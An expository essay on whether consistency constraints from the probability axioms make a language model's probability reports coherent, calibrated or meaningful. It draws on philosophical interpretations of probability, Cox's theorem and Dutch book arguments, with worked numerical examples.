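# Whether consistency constraints make an AI system's probability reports interpretable or calibrated

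## Coherence, calibration and meaning: three different properties

A probability report is a number between 0 and 1 that an AI system gives, or that someone reads out of it, for a stated proposition. Large language models produce such reports when a user asks how likely something is, and some commercial systems produce only these reports. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) examines Jev, a "typed-decision" model from the company TypeSafe, which takes a text and a declared question and returns probabilities for the permitted answers instead of a written reply. Other software then acts on the numbers. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives the example of a support desk that sorts its tickets by two such numbers. A ticket goes to billing if the probability of a refund request is high enough, and to first-line support if the probability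 of any other request is high enough, so it is assigned to both if both numbers are high enough.

A consistency constraint is a relation that probability theory requires among a system's answers. For example, the probabilities it gives for a claim and for the claim's negation must sum to 1. Developers can use these constraints to test a finished system or to penalize violations during training. The benefit of obeying them is hard to judge without separating three easily confused properties: agreement among the answers (coherence), agreement between the answers and observed frequencies (calibration), and a definite meaning for each number.

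### The axioms and three consequences

The constraints all come from a short list of axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. For finitely many events, start with the set Ω of all possible cases, exactly one of which is the actual one. An event is a subset of Ω, and a probability measure P assigns each event a number so that:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A;
2. P(Ω) = 1;
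3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) also states the axioms for sentences. In this version, every logical truth gets probability 1 and the third axiom applies to logically incompatible sentences. This version is often more natural for AI systems because they answer questions phrased as sentences, though the mathematics is the same.

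The complement rule follows directly. A and not-A cannot both happen, and together they cover Ω, so P(A) + P(not A) = P(Ω) = 1.

Monotonicity takes one more step to derive. If A implies B, then B can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, with A or without it. By the third axiom, P(B) is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. The first is P(A) and the second cannot be negative, so P(B) ≥ P(A). Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate this with football. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

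The law of total probability needs a definition first. The conditional probability of X given Z is P(X | Z) = P(X and Z) / P(Z), provided P(Z) is above zero. Now let Z₁, …, Z_K be alternatives of which exactly one holds. The event X splits into the non-overlapping pieces "X and Z₁", "X and Z₂" and so on, and adding them up gives

P(X) = P(Z₁) P(X | Z₁) + … + P(Z_K) P(X | Z_K).

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a news source being careful and 0.4 to its being careless, and would assign a claim from that source probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its direct answer for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests current language models this way. In these tests, the source's reliability is a latent statement, meaning that the prompt never states it and the model has to infer it from a track record.

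The probability axioms assign 1 to the certain event and 0 to the impossible one, but they don't set any other starting values. They only let us calculate some probabilities from others we already have.

### Coherence, and why evaluators like it

A set of reports is coherent if some single probability measure could have produced all of them. In Kato's geometric description, each possible case is a list of the propositions' truth values, written as ones and zeros. For "rain" and "no rain", the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probability measure assigns weights to the cases, so the coherent sets of reports are exactly the weighted averages of these lists. The pair (0.3, 0.7) is such an average, but (0.7, 0.6) is not. Li and colleagues use the second pair as their example of incoherence, in which a system assigns 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to its lacking support.

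A model can pass one consistency check and still be incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three labels applies to an item, and a model assigns probability 0.5 to each label and 0.5 to each label's negation. Every negation pair sums to 1, but the probabilities of the three labels sum to 1.5 when they should sum to 1. Li and colleagues therefore compare more than negations. They ask ten linked questions about each item: for each label, whether it applies, whether it does not, and whether one of the other two does, plus one question asking which label applies.

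Coherence is also a matter of degree in practice. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that an election model is still useful if it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They score violations on a continuous scale, and count a negation check as failed when the violation is about as large as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, or worse.

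Consistency checks appeal to people who evaluate AI because they don't require labels (recorded true answers). An evaluator can ask related questions, compare the answers and get a result immediately. Labels are often hard to get. Kato notes that outcomes may arrive weeks after a system has answered, or never, that some questions have no single right answer, and that people write new questions faster than anyone can build labelled test sets. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Fluri and colleagues mention bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a suspect held in jail would have committed another crime.

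Fluri and colleagues were mainly worried about systems that become better than any human who might grade them, as chess engines already have. They found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which cannot affect who wins, changed the engine Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. A person can spot this error without playing better chess than Leela. The researchers acknowledge, however, that an inconsistency proves only that at least one of the answers is wrong, not which one.

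### Calibration and the Brier score

Reports are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the propositions given a probability of 0.7 are true. Calibration is a property of a collection of reports, so a single report of 0.7 on one election is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Coherence, by contrast, can fail even when all the reports are about that one election.

Calibration error measures the gap. Group the reports by value, and let a group contain n of the N reports, with stated probability p and a fraction q of true propositions. Then

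calibration error = the sum over groups of (n/N) × |p − q|.

Real systems report many slightly different probabilities, so evaluators usually group nearby values into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average reported probability in each bin with the fraction of statements in that bin that are true.

The Brier score works one report at a time. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the proposition turned out true and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty for forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the probability it holds. A little algebra shows why. If the proposition is true with probability q, the expected penalty for reporting p is

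q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the only part that depends on p vanishes when p = q.

The same expression gives the average score of a group of reports when each report has value p and a fraction q of the propositions are true. The term (p − q)² is a penalty for miscalibration. The term q(1 − q) is small when nearly all the propositions in the group are true or nearly all are false, so reports that sort true propositions from false ones score better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measures this sorting ability separately from calibration, since a signal can have either one without the other.

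### Three forecasters of rain

Suppose it rains on 3 days out of 10, and every morning each of three forecasters gives one number for "it will rain today" and another for "it will not rain today".

| Forecaster | Rain | No rain | Sum of the pair | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | always 0.3 | always 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Y | always 0.8 | always 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
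| Z | 1 on wet days, 0 on dry days | always 0.7 | 1.7 on wet days, 0.7 on dry days | 0 | 0.105 |

X is coherent and calibrated, but useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. Y is also coherent, but both its probabilities are off by 0.5. No consistency check can detect this error, because a valid probability measure can assign 0.8 to rain. Kato uses a similar counterexample to make the general point that a predictor with coherent answers passes every check, however little those answers have to do with the truth.

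Z is the odd one. When Z gives 1 for rain it always rains, and when Z gives 0 it never does. When Z gives 0.7 for no rain, which is every day, it stays dry on 7 days in 10. So each answer is calibrated. Yet the pair sums to 1.7 or to 0.7 and never to 1. (Kato's published version uses an event that happens half the time, with a constant ½ for its negation.)

Z does satisfy the complement rule on average. Over ten days its sums total 3 × 1.7 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.1 + 4.9 = 10, or 1 per day. If a forecaster's answers about rain are calibrated, their average must equal the frequency of rain, here 0.3, and the average of calibrated answers about no rain must equal 0.7. Frequencies obey the axioms, so these averages do too. Kato proves more generally that calibrated answers to any set of related questions are coherent on average. They can still be incoherent on a given day. Coherence on average also does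 not imply calibration, since Y's sums average 1 although Y is not calibrated.

Z is calibrated only when its two answers are examined separately. On the mornings when Z gave the pair (1, 0.7), it always rained, so its 0.7 for no rain was far too high. Kato accordingly distinguishes calibration of each answer given its own value from calibration given the whole set of answers. Z has only the first kind, which is also the only kind that evaluations can measure when they test one form of question at a time, as most do.

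Z can be made coherent in more than one way. If we keep its answers about rain and replace the other number with one minus the rain report, we get a perfect forecaster with a Brier score of 0. If we instead keep the constant 0.7 and change the rain reports to match, we get X. Coherence gives no reason to prefer one repair over the other. Averaging the two repairs gives a probability of rain of 0.65 on wet days and 0.15 on dry ones. The Brier score improves from 0.105 to 0.0525, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.21, because it rains on every day that gets 0.65 and on none that gets 0.15. So making answers coherent can improve forecasts by one standard and worsen them by another.

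### Where the number comes from

It is usually clear which number a weather forecaster is reporting, but there are three common ways, called readouts, to get a probability from a language model. The model can write the probability in its answer. A researcher can also compute it from token probabilities. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so the researcher can look up the probability it assigned to "yes", or to the words of a particular answer. Finally, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input and estimates, say, whether a forecast is correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses all three.

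Different readouts of a model's probabilities can disagree. Li and colleagues tested one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same negation pairs with two readouts. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 with first-token probabilities and 0.122 with written probabilities. As Li and colleagues write, "An LLM has no single probability for an answer." It therefore makes little sense to ask how coherent a model is without naming a readout.

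Even one readout can give very different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. They held each model's answer and its label fixed and varied only the text before the answer when computing its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally elicited the answer. The average score was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. The experimenters' choice of text therefore determined whether the same answers looked mostly underconfident or uniformly overconfident.

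Written probabilities, token probabilities and probe outputs measure different things. A written probability is a claim about the answer. A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce those words at that point in a text, and Kim and Kang caution that it need not be the probability that the answer is correct. If a model could equally well write "FBI" or "Federal Bureau of Investigation", the probability is split between the two wordings, even though the model is no less sure of the agency. Researchers fit probes to labels, so a probe's output depends on what the labels recorded. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that any evaluation state which kind of signal it tests, and counts a model's behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer, as a further kind.

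### Two questions in one

A report is interpretable when one can tell which proposition it is about and what kind of quantity it measures. (This sense of interpretability is unrelated to the study of a network's internal mechanisms.) Calibration does not establish either of these. X's 0.3 might be a figure copied from climate records, a degree of belief about today, or a measure of how strongly this morning's evidence supports rain. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these a probability is, and X's record would look the same in each case. Reports with a clear meaning can also be miscalibrated. We might know for certain that Y's 0.8 is a sincere degree of belief about today's weather, but Y could be overestimating the chance of rain after just moving from a much wetter city.

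Whether consistency constraints make an AI system's probability reports "interpretable or calibrated" is two questions. The first is whether satisfying the probability axioms gives the numbers a definite meaning, so that we know what quantity a report of 0.7 measures. The second is whether satisfying the axioms brings the numbers closer to the frequencies with which the propositions turn out true. Where labels exist, they can settle the second question for a given system and set of propositions. The first needs a different kind of argument, because even a complete record of which propositions were true would not establish what the numbers mean.

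## What the axioms leave open about meaning

Shares of a country's land satisfy Kolmogorov's three axioms. If P(A) is the share that lies in region A, then no share is negative, the whole country has a share of 1, and two regions that do not overlap have a combined share equal to the sum of their separate shares. Land shares therefore also obey all the rules that follow from the axioms. For example, if 60% of the land is in the north, and forest covers 90% of the north and 40% of the south, then forest covers 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the country. The same calculation came up earlier for a news source that might be careful or careless, but here the numbers are proportions of land and involve no uncertainty.

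Shares of votes also satisfy the probability axioms if every voter picks exactly one party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further examples, including mass, length, volume and the function that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. None of these is what people mean by "probability". If an AI system's reports satisfy every consistency constraint, we know they behave like shares of some whole, but we don't know what they are shares of.

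### Salmon's criteria and the main readings

In 1966 the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon set out three criteria for an interpretation of probability, meaning an account of what P stands for. An interpretation is admissible if it makes the axioms true. It is ascertainable if there is in principle some method for finding the values. It is applicable if it can serve as a guide to life. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats applicability as a cluster of demands, including that an interpretation explain why more probable events generally happen more often, and why a rational person is more confident of them and acts accordingly.

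Land area is admissible and ascertainable, but it is not applicable, because a region's size gives us no reason to expect anything to happen there. Consistency checks test only admissibility, and philosophers apply that criterion rather loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that Salmon's axioms, as he wrote them, contradict each other. These axioms imply that, relative to an empty class, a claim and its negation both have probability 1, but also that the two probabilities sum to 1. No interpretation could satisfy contradictory axioms, yet Salmon's discussion of the other two criteria still stands.

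Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "it will rain here tomorrow". On the frequency reading, 0.7 is the fraction of days like tomorrow on which it rains. We can find this by counting, but only after deciding which days are like tomorrow. October days and days after a drop in air pressure will probably give different fractions. If we count only tomorrow itself, the frequency is 0 or 1. Some frequentists define probability as the frequency that the trials would approach if they went on forever. Any finite record is consistent with any value of that limit, and these limiting frequencies violate countable additivity, the version of the third axiom that covers infinitely many events.

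On the propensity reading, 0.7 measures the tendency of the present physical conditions to produce rain. This reading can apply to a single day, but critics object that nobody can test a claim about a single-case tendency. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that tendencies do not obey the standard rules of probability, which let us reverse a conditional probability. A sick patient may have some propensity to test positive, but it makes little sense to say that a positive result has a propensity to have come from a sick patient. The propensity reading is also awkward for many questions that people ask language models, such as whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, because the answer is no longer a matter of chance.

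On the logical reading, which Rudolf Carnap worked out in most detail, 0.7 measures how strongly the evidence supports rain, whatever anyone believes. Many such measures satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which to use. For example, three days, each rainy or dry, can form eight sequences. If every sequence has weight 1/8, a rainy first day leaves the probability of rain on the third day at 1/2. Carnap's favoured measure gives weight 1/4 to each possible number of rainy days (none, one, two or three) and divides that weight equally among the sequences with that number. A rainy first day then raises the probability for the third day from 1/2 to 2/3. Both measures are coherent, and infinitely many others, like Carnap's, allow learning from experience. Timothy Williamson keeps the idea of evidential support without claiming that logic determines it, but he refuses to define it by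 any method of measurement, so its values are hard to find out.

On the subjective reading, 0.7 is a credence, a degree of belief that some agent holds. Real people's credences often violate the axioms, so subjectivists restrict the reading to rational agents, whose credences satisfy them. The subjective reading connects easily with decisions, since agents act on their credences. Its connection with frequencies is weaker, because a coherent agent can be confident of almost anything.

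These readings can give different numbers for the same sentence. In one of Williamson's examples, a proposed law of nature may have an objective chance of 1 even though the present evidence is strongly against it, and everyone may be irrationally certain of it anyway.

Satisfying the axioms is not sufficient for being a probability, as land area shows, and it may not be necessary either. Limiting frequencies and propensities both have trouble with the axioms, yet philosophers still treat them as serious candidates for interpreting probability. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, denies that one calculus unites all the interpretations and recommends treating each as a separate subject whose structure determines the right calculus for it.

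### What de Finetti and Cox add

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that rationality requires only coherent credences and a rule for updating them on new evidence. An agent can meet both requirements and still be certain that a sentence rules the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares coherence to consistency among ordinary beliefs, and objects that the view has nothing for credences that corresponds to truth for beliefs.

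De Finetti defined the meaning of a credence through betting rather than deriving it from coherence. Your probability for E is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. Coherence is a requirement on those prices, because incoherent ones expose you to a sure loss. Writing "0.7" does not commit a language model to trading at that price, so the definition does not yet apply to it.

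Cox's theorem starts further back. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox assumed only that a real number, Bel(V | U), represents the plausibility of V given U, and asked how such numbers must combine. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, states the two main assumptions:

1. Bel(not V | U) depends only on Bel(V | U).
2. Bel(V and V′ | U) depends only on Bel(V | U) and Bel(V′ | V and U).

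Cox also assumed that the functions expressing these dependencies are smooth (twice differentiable). He concluded that some rescaling of Bel is a probability measure.

Reports can satisfy Cox's assumptions and still need rescaling before they are probabilities. Suppose a system starts from a coherent probability p but reports (p + p²)/2. If p is 0.7 for rain, it reports 0.595 for rain and 0.195 for no rain, which sum to 0.79. These reports satisfy Cox's assumptions because we can recover p from each of them, but they break the complement rule, and if p matched observed frequencies, the reports would not. Cox's theorem also does not define "plausibility", which is just the name he gave Bel at the start. Every assumption still holds if Bel(V | U) is the share of region U covered by forest V.

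The proof also has a gap, because it requires that combining three conditional plausibilities give the same result however they are grouped. Cox's argument establishes this only for triples of values that actually occur, and a finite set of cases has only finitely many such triples. Halpern constructs an example with 12 cases in which Bel satisfies both assumptions with smooth functions, and even satisfies the complement rule and additivity. But combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 with one grouping and slightly less with the other, so no rescaling can turn Bel into a probability measure.

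The mathematician Jeff Paris repaired the proof in 1994 by assuming that the values lie densely between 0 and 1, which requires infinitely many cases. Halpern notes in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that this assumption makes the theorem inapplicable to finite domains, including many in AI. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) found that no existing proof covered both the roll of two dice and the infinite spaces of functions used in some Bayesian statistics. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proved a uniqueness theorem for finite domains without the density assumption or either of the two numbered assumptions. That theorem matches plausibilities to probabilities while preserving their order, so it too concerns the form of the numbers and not what they are about.

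### Swapping rain and wind

The readings above are all interpretations of P. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that philosophers have paid less attention to interpreting the things that have probabilities. For a system that answers in words, knowing what the sentences are about is as important as knowing what P is.

Suppose a system's reports come from a coherent measure Q over the four combinations of rain and wind, and we swap the words "rain" and "wind" in every sentence without changing the numbers.

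| Case | Q | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rain, no wind | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wind, no rain | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Q gives rain 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and wind 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The swapped system gives rain 0.4 and wind 0.7. Both give "rain or wind" 0.8. Q's probability of wind given rain is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the swapped system gives the same number for rain given wind. Every consistency check on the swapped system is a check on Q with "rain" and "wind" exchanged, so if Q passes them all, the swapped system does too.

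The swapped reports have two possible explanations. The system may use the words as we do and expect different weather, or it may expect the same weather as Q and use "wind" to mean rain. Its coherence is no evidence for one explanation over the other. Researchers who search a network's activations for a coherent signal face a similar problem, because a probe can satisfy the constraints while tracking the wrong feature.

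### Rain, and what an expert would say about rain

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model's number for "it will rain" might be the probability that an expert would assert "it will rain". For any sentence X, let E(X) be the probability that the expert would assert X. Suppose the expert's assertions are complete, meaning that the expert asserts either X or its negation for every sentence X, and logically consistent, meaning that they could all be true together.

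E then satisfies the axioms. It is never negative, because it is the probability of an event. Logical truths get 1, because the expert must assert them or else assert a contradiction. Suppose A and B are incompatible, so the expert never asserts both. An expert who asserts "A or B" must also assert one of them, since otherwise completeness would require asserting "not A" and "not B", which together contradict "A or B". Conversely, an expert who asserts either one must also assert "A or B", since completeness would otherwise require denying it, which would be inconsistent. So E(A or B) = E(A) + E(B).

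E can still differ from the probability of the events themselves. Suppose the probability is 0.65 that the expert predicts rain and it rains, 0.15 that the expert predicts rain and it stays dry, 0.05 that the expert predicts dry weather and it rains, and 0.15 that the expert predicts dry weather and it stays dry. Then the probability of rain is 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70, while the probability that the expert asserts rain is 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80. The corresponding probabilities for no rain are 0.30 and 0.20. Both the event probabilities and the assertion probabilities sum to 1, so both are coherent.

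Real experts leave many things unsaid. If an expert has a 0.60 probability of saying it will rain, a 0.15 probability of saying it won't, and otherwise stays silent, the two probabilities sum to 0.75, not the 1 that the complement rule requires. Consistency constraints can therefore exclude a model that reports how often people assert things, but not one that reports what an idealised expert with an opinion on everything would assert.

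Adopting an expert's opinion may be sensible. When the expert is a forecaster who announces probabilities, philosophers express this trust as P(A | the forecaster gives A probability x) = x. The axioms do not determine which forecasters deserve it. Scientist AI, a proposed system covered later, is designed to keep claims about the world separate from claims about what people say.

### Whether more constraints would settle the meaning

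These examples are small. A real model also answers questions about drizzle, gales and umbrellas, so a system that confuses rain with wind will sometimes contradict itself. Drizzle implies rain, so if Q gives drizzle 0.5 and we swap only "rain" and "wind", the swapped system gives rain 0.4, which is less than drizzle and violates monotonicity. We can restore coherence by also swapping "drizzle" with "gale", since a gale implies wind, but not every word in a large vocabulary will have such a partner.

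However, we can create rivals without swapping any words. Suppose exactly one of drizzle, heavier rain and dry weather will occur, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so that rain gets 0.7. If we exchange the last two numbers, rain gets 0.8, the number that "drizzle or dry weather" had before, and drizzle still implies rain. However many possible cases there are, reshuffling their weights still gives a probability measure, so adding logical constraints will never eliminate all the rivals.

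We can narrow the candidate interpretations a great deal by adding information to the axioms. One addition is a preference for simpler readings, which an interpreter could reasonably use to reject the bizarre reading of "rain" as "drizzle or dry weather". Another is the fact that umbrella sales depend more on rain than on wind, which lets us check which word the model associates with umbrellas.

Adding consistency constraints cannot rule out the expert's probabilities, E, because E already satisfies every constraint that a probability measure must. Labels can help where experts make mistakes. In the example above, it rains on 70% of such days, so labels recording the weather would count against the expert's 0.80. But if experts also wrote the labels, the labels would favour E.

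### Credence as a guide to action

Frank Ramsey and David Lewis fixed an agent's credences by their role in action. In 1926 Ramsey showed how to derive credences and utilities (measures of how much the agent values each outcome) from preferences alone. He starts with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, but is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". The agent's credence in heads must then be 1/2, and Ramsey uses this even gamble to build a scale of utilities, u. If the agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C otherwise, the credence in X is

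P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

Suppose an organiser values a dry outdoor party at 100, an outdoor party in the rain at 0 and an indoor party at 30. If she is indifferent between booking indoors and outdoors, her credence in dry weather is 30/100 = 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for rain.

A state's causes and effects can help identify what it is about when words have been swapped. Suppose someone reports a probability of 0.7 for "wind", but the state behind that report leads them to carry an umbrella and grows stronger when they see rain approaching on radar. It is then reasonable to say that the state is about rain.

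Lewis proposed two accounts of credence that don't follow from the axioms. In the first, an agent's credences are the probabilities that, together with a set of utilities, best make sense of the agent's dispositions to act. The second, his Principal Principle, connects credence to physical chance. Under this principle, before any other evidence comes in, a rational agent's credence in A, given that the chance of A is x, should be x.

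Critics note that functions that violate the probability axioms can also represent the same preferences, and ask why the probabilistic version should count as the agent's real credences. Another objection is that we can imagine a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences, so that no choices reveal what he believes. Defenders reply that even the monk would prefer truth to falsehood. Language models make the monk example more realistic, because a model that only answers questions performs few actions for us to interpret. At the support desk in Kato's example, the developers chose the thresholds, so we can learn more about their preferences than about the model's from how tickets are routed. A model that books venues and buys equipment would make more choices that we could interpret.

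### Whether language models have credences

Researchers often attribute confidence to language models without studying the models' choices. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether these claims are literal and whether they are true.

Some writers conclude that when researchers attribute confidence to an AI model, they generally mean it literally. The researchers offer measurements as evidence for these claims, and they attribute confidence about films and logic as well as about the next token. Some also say they want honest models, and warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, which assumes that the model's own confidence is something other than the numbers it gives. This is a good argument about what the researchers mean, but it does not show that they are right.

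Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models report about themselves, because training teaches models to imitate human language. Probes can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true, so the activations contain some information about truth. But a desire that happened to correlate with the truth could carry the same information, and even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

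They also doubt that the usual methods would measure credences if models had them. One method is to ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* 40 times out of 100, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, it is assigned a credence of about 0.4 that Fincher directed the film. These fractions sum to 1 because they are shares of the same 100 answers.

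The fractions also depend on settings the user chooses. A language model computes a score x for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(x/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" are possible and the score for "Yes" is higher by 1. Then "Yes" gets probability 0.88 at T = 0.5, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. The two probabilities sum to 1 at each temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using T = 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full distribution. This removes the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match the model's credences.

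Another problem is that token probabilities are assigned to words, so they have to be converted into credences in propositions. Keeling and Street consider several principles for doing this. Suppose that after the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model gives "Yes" 0.50, other affirmative words 0.15, negative words 0.15, "probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Taking the probability of "Yes" as the credence gives 0.50, but ignores other words that mean the same thing. Including them gives 0.65, but the affirmative and negative totals then sum to only 0.80. Dividing each total by 0.80 gives 0.81 for the proposition and 0.19 against. These satisfy the complement rule only because we divided by their sum. The calculation also leaves out "probably", which expresses a relevant attitude, and there is no obvious way to combine its probability with that of "Yes". Rewording the question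 can change all these numbers.

Keeling and Street acknowledge that an engineer who only wants calibrated estimates does not need the model to have credences. The engineer could define a report of 0.7 as an estimate of how often answers of a specified kind are true. That definition would make the report interpretable without any claim about the model's mind.

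## What the coherence theorems prove about a single set of reports

Two classic arguments against incoherent probability reports rest on theorems about a single set of reports. In the first, the reports are betting prices, and an opponent could trade against them at a guaranteed profit. In the second, they are estimates, and some coherent set of estimates would be closer to the truth whatever happens. Neither proof uses frequencies, and theorems about long sequences of forecasts need further assumptions.

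### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a system reports p₁, …, pₙ for the events E₁, …, Eₙ and will buy or sell a bet on each event at the price it reports. Each bet pays 1 if its event happens and 0 if it does not. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, where a positive stake means buying that many bets from the system and a negative stake means selling them to it. The bettor's profit is

b₁(v₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(vₙ − pₙ),

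where vᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ happens and 0 otherwise. The stakes form a Dutch book if this profit is positive in every possible case. De Finetti's theorem states that a Dutch book exists if and only if the reports are incoherent.

One direction of the equivalence is that coherent reports allow no Dutch book. If the reports come from a probability measure, the average value of vᵢ under that measure is pᵢ. Each bet, and therefore every combination of bets, then has an average profit of 0, so the profit cannot be positive in every case.

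The other direction uses the geometric picture from earlier, in which the coherent sets of reports are the weighted averages of the possible lists of truth values. These averages form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. An incoherent list of reports p lies outside the set. Let p* be the coherent point closest to p, and let the bettor use the stakes b = p* − p. For any possible list of truth values v, the profit is

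b · (v − p) = b · (v − p*) + b · b,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The last term is the squared distance from p to p*, which is positive. The term before it cannot be negative. If it were, we could move a little way from p* towards v, stay inside the convex set and get closer to p, but p* was already the closest point. So the bettor's profit is at least the squared distance, whatever happens.

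If a system reports P(A) = P(not A) = 0.6, the closest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5). Both stakes are therefore −0.1, so the bettor sells the system a tenth of each bet. The system pays 0.06 for each, or 0.12 in total. Exactly one of the bets pays off, returning 0.10, so the system loses 0.02 whether or not A is true.

### The size of the best Dutch book

With stakes of −1 on each bet the same system would lose 0.2, and with stakes of −1,000 it would lose 200. The size of a loss therefore says little about how incoherent the reports are unless we limit the stakes. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, does this by limiting the total stake to 1:

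L(p) = the largest possible value of the bettor's worst-case profit, subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are linear. L(p) is 0 exactly when the reports are coherent, and otherwise it is the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake.

For the pair (0.6, 0.6), the bettor's profit is 0.4b₁ − 0.6b₂ if A is true and −0.6b₁ + 0.4b₂ if A is false. The average of the two is −0.1(b₁ + b₂), which cannot exceed 0.1 when the total stake is at most 1. The smaller profit cannot exceed the average, so no choice of stakes guarantees more than 0.1. Stakes of −0.5 on each bet guarantee exactly 0.1, since the profit is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 in either case, so L(p) = 0.1. The sure loss of 0.2 came from a total stake of 2, which is also 0.1 per unit staked.

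The program also detects incoherence that simpler checks miss. The earlier model passed every negation check by giving 0.5 to each of three labels and to each label's negation, although exactly one label applies. A bettor who sells this model one bet on each label collects 1.5 and pays out 1, for a sure profit of 0.5 on a total stake of 3. No other choice of stakes guarantees a larger profit per unit staked, so L(p) = 1/6.

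Computing L(p) takes time polynomial in the number of events and possible cases, but each logically independent event doubles the number of cases. Twenty such events give more than a million cases.

### What a passing score establishes

Coherence is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding a Dutch book, so a score of L(p) = 0 means that the collected answers are coherent. Andrews points out that no further test of the same answers could find a violation of the axioms. A test that covers only negations can miss violations, as the three labels show.

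A coherent set of reports can become incoherent when the system answers another question. A system that gives rain a probability of 0.7 and wind 0.4 is coherent so far, but giving "rain and wind" 0.5 would make it incoherent, because that is more than it gave wind alone. Rewording a question can have the same effect, so Andrews would include several wordings and count disagreements between them as violations. He would also keep the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout a batch of questions, because the theorem concerns a single agent's prices and it is unclear whether a model's answers in different roles should agree.

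Passing shows only that at least one probability measure fits the answers, and usually many do. The reports for rain and wind fit any measure that gives "rain and wind" a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The theorem does not imply that the model uses one of these measures to produce its answers, or that any of them predicts the weather well. Andrews stresses this limit and proposes the penalty as a supplement to other training signals and evaluations.

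### Objections to the betting argument

Hardly anyone disputes de Finetti's theorem, but philosophers disagree about whether exposure to a sure loss makes incoherent credences irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the main objections.

An incoherent agent loses nothing if it refuses to bet or never meets a clever bookmaker, and it might even profit. If someone buys both bets from the system that reports (0.6, 0.6), the system collects 1.2 and pays out 1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and notes that it seems to count in favour of incoherence as much as the Dutch book counts against it. His repair is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent agents can then make sure gains too, for instance by buying bets on A and on not-A at 0.4 each, so the two kinds of agent differ only in their exposure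 to sure losses.

Fair bets can also be unattractive in combination. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not on both at once. Stating the payoffs in utilities instead of dollars helps, but the argument still works only if the value of a set of bets equals the sum of their separate values.

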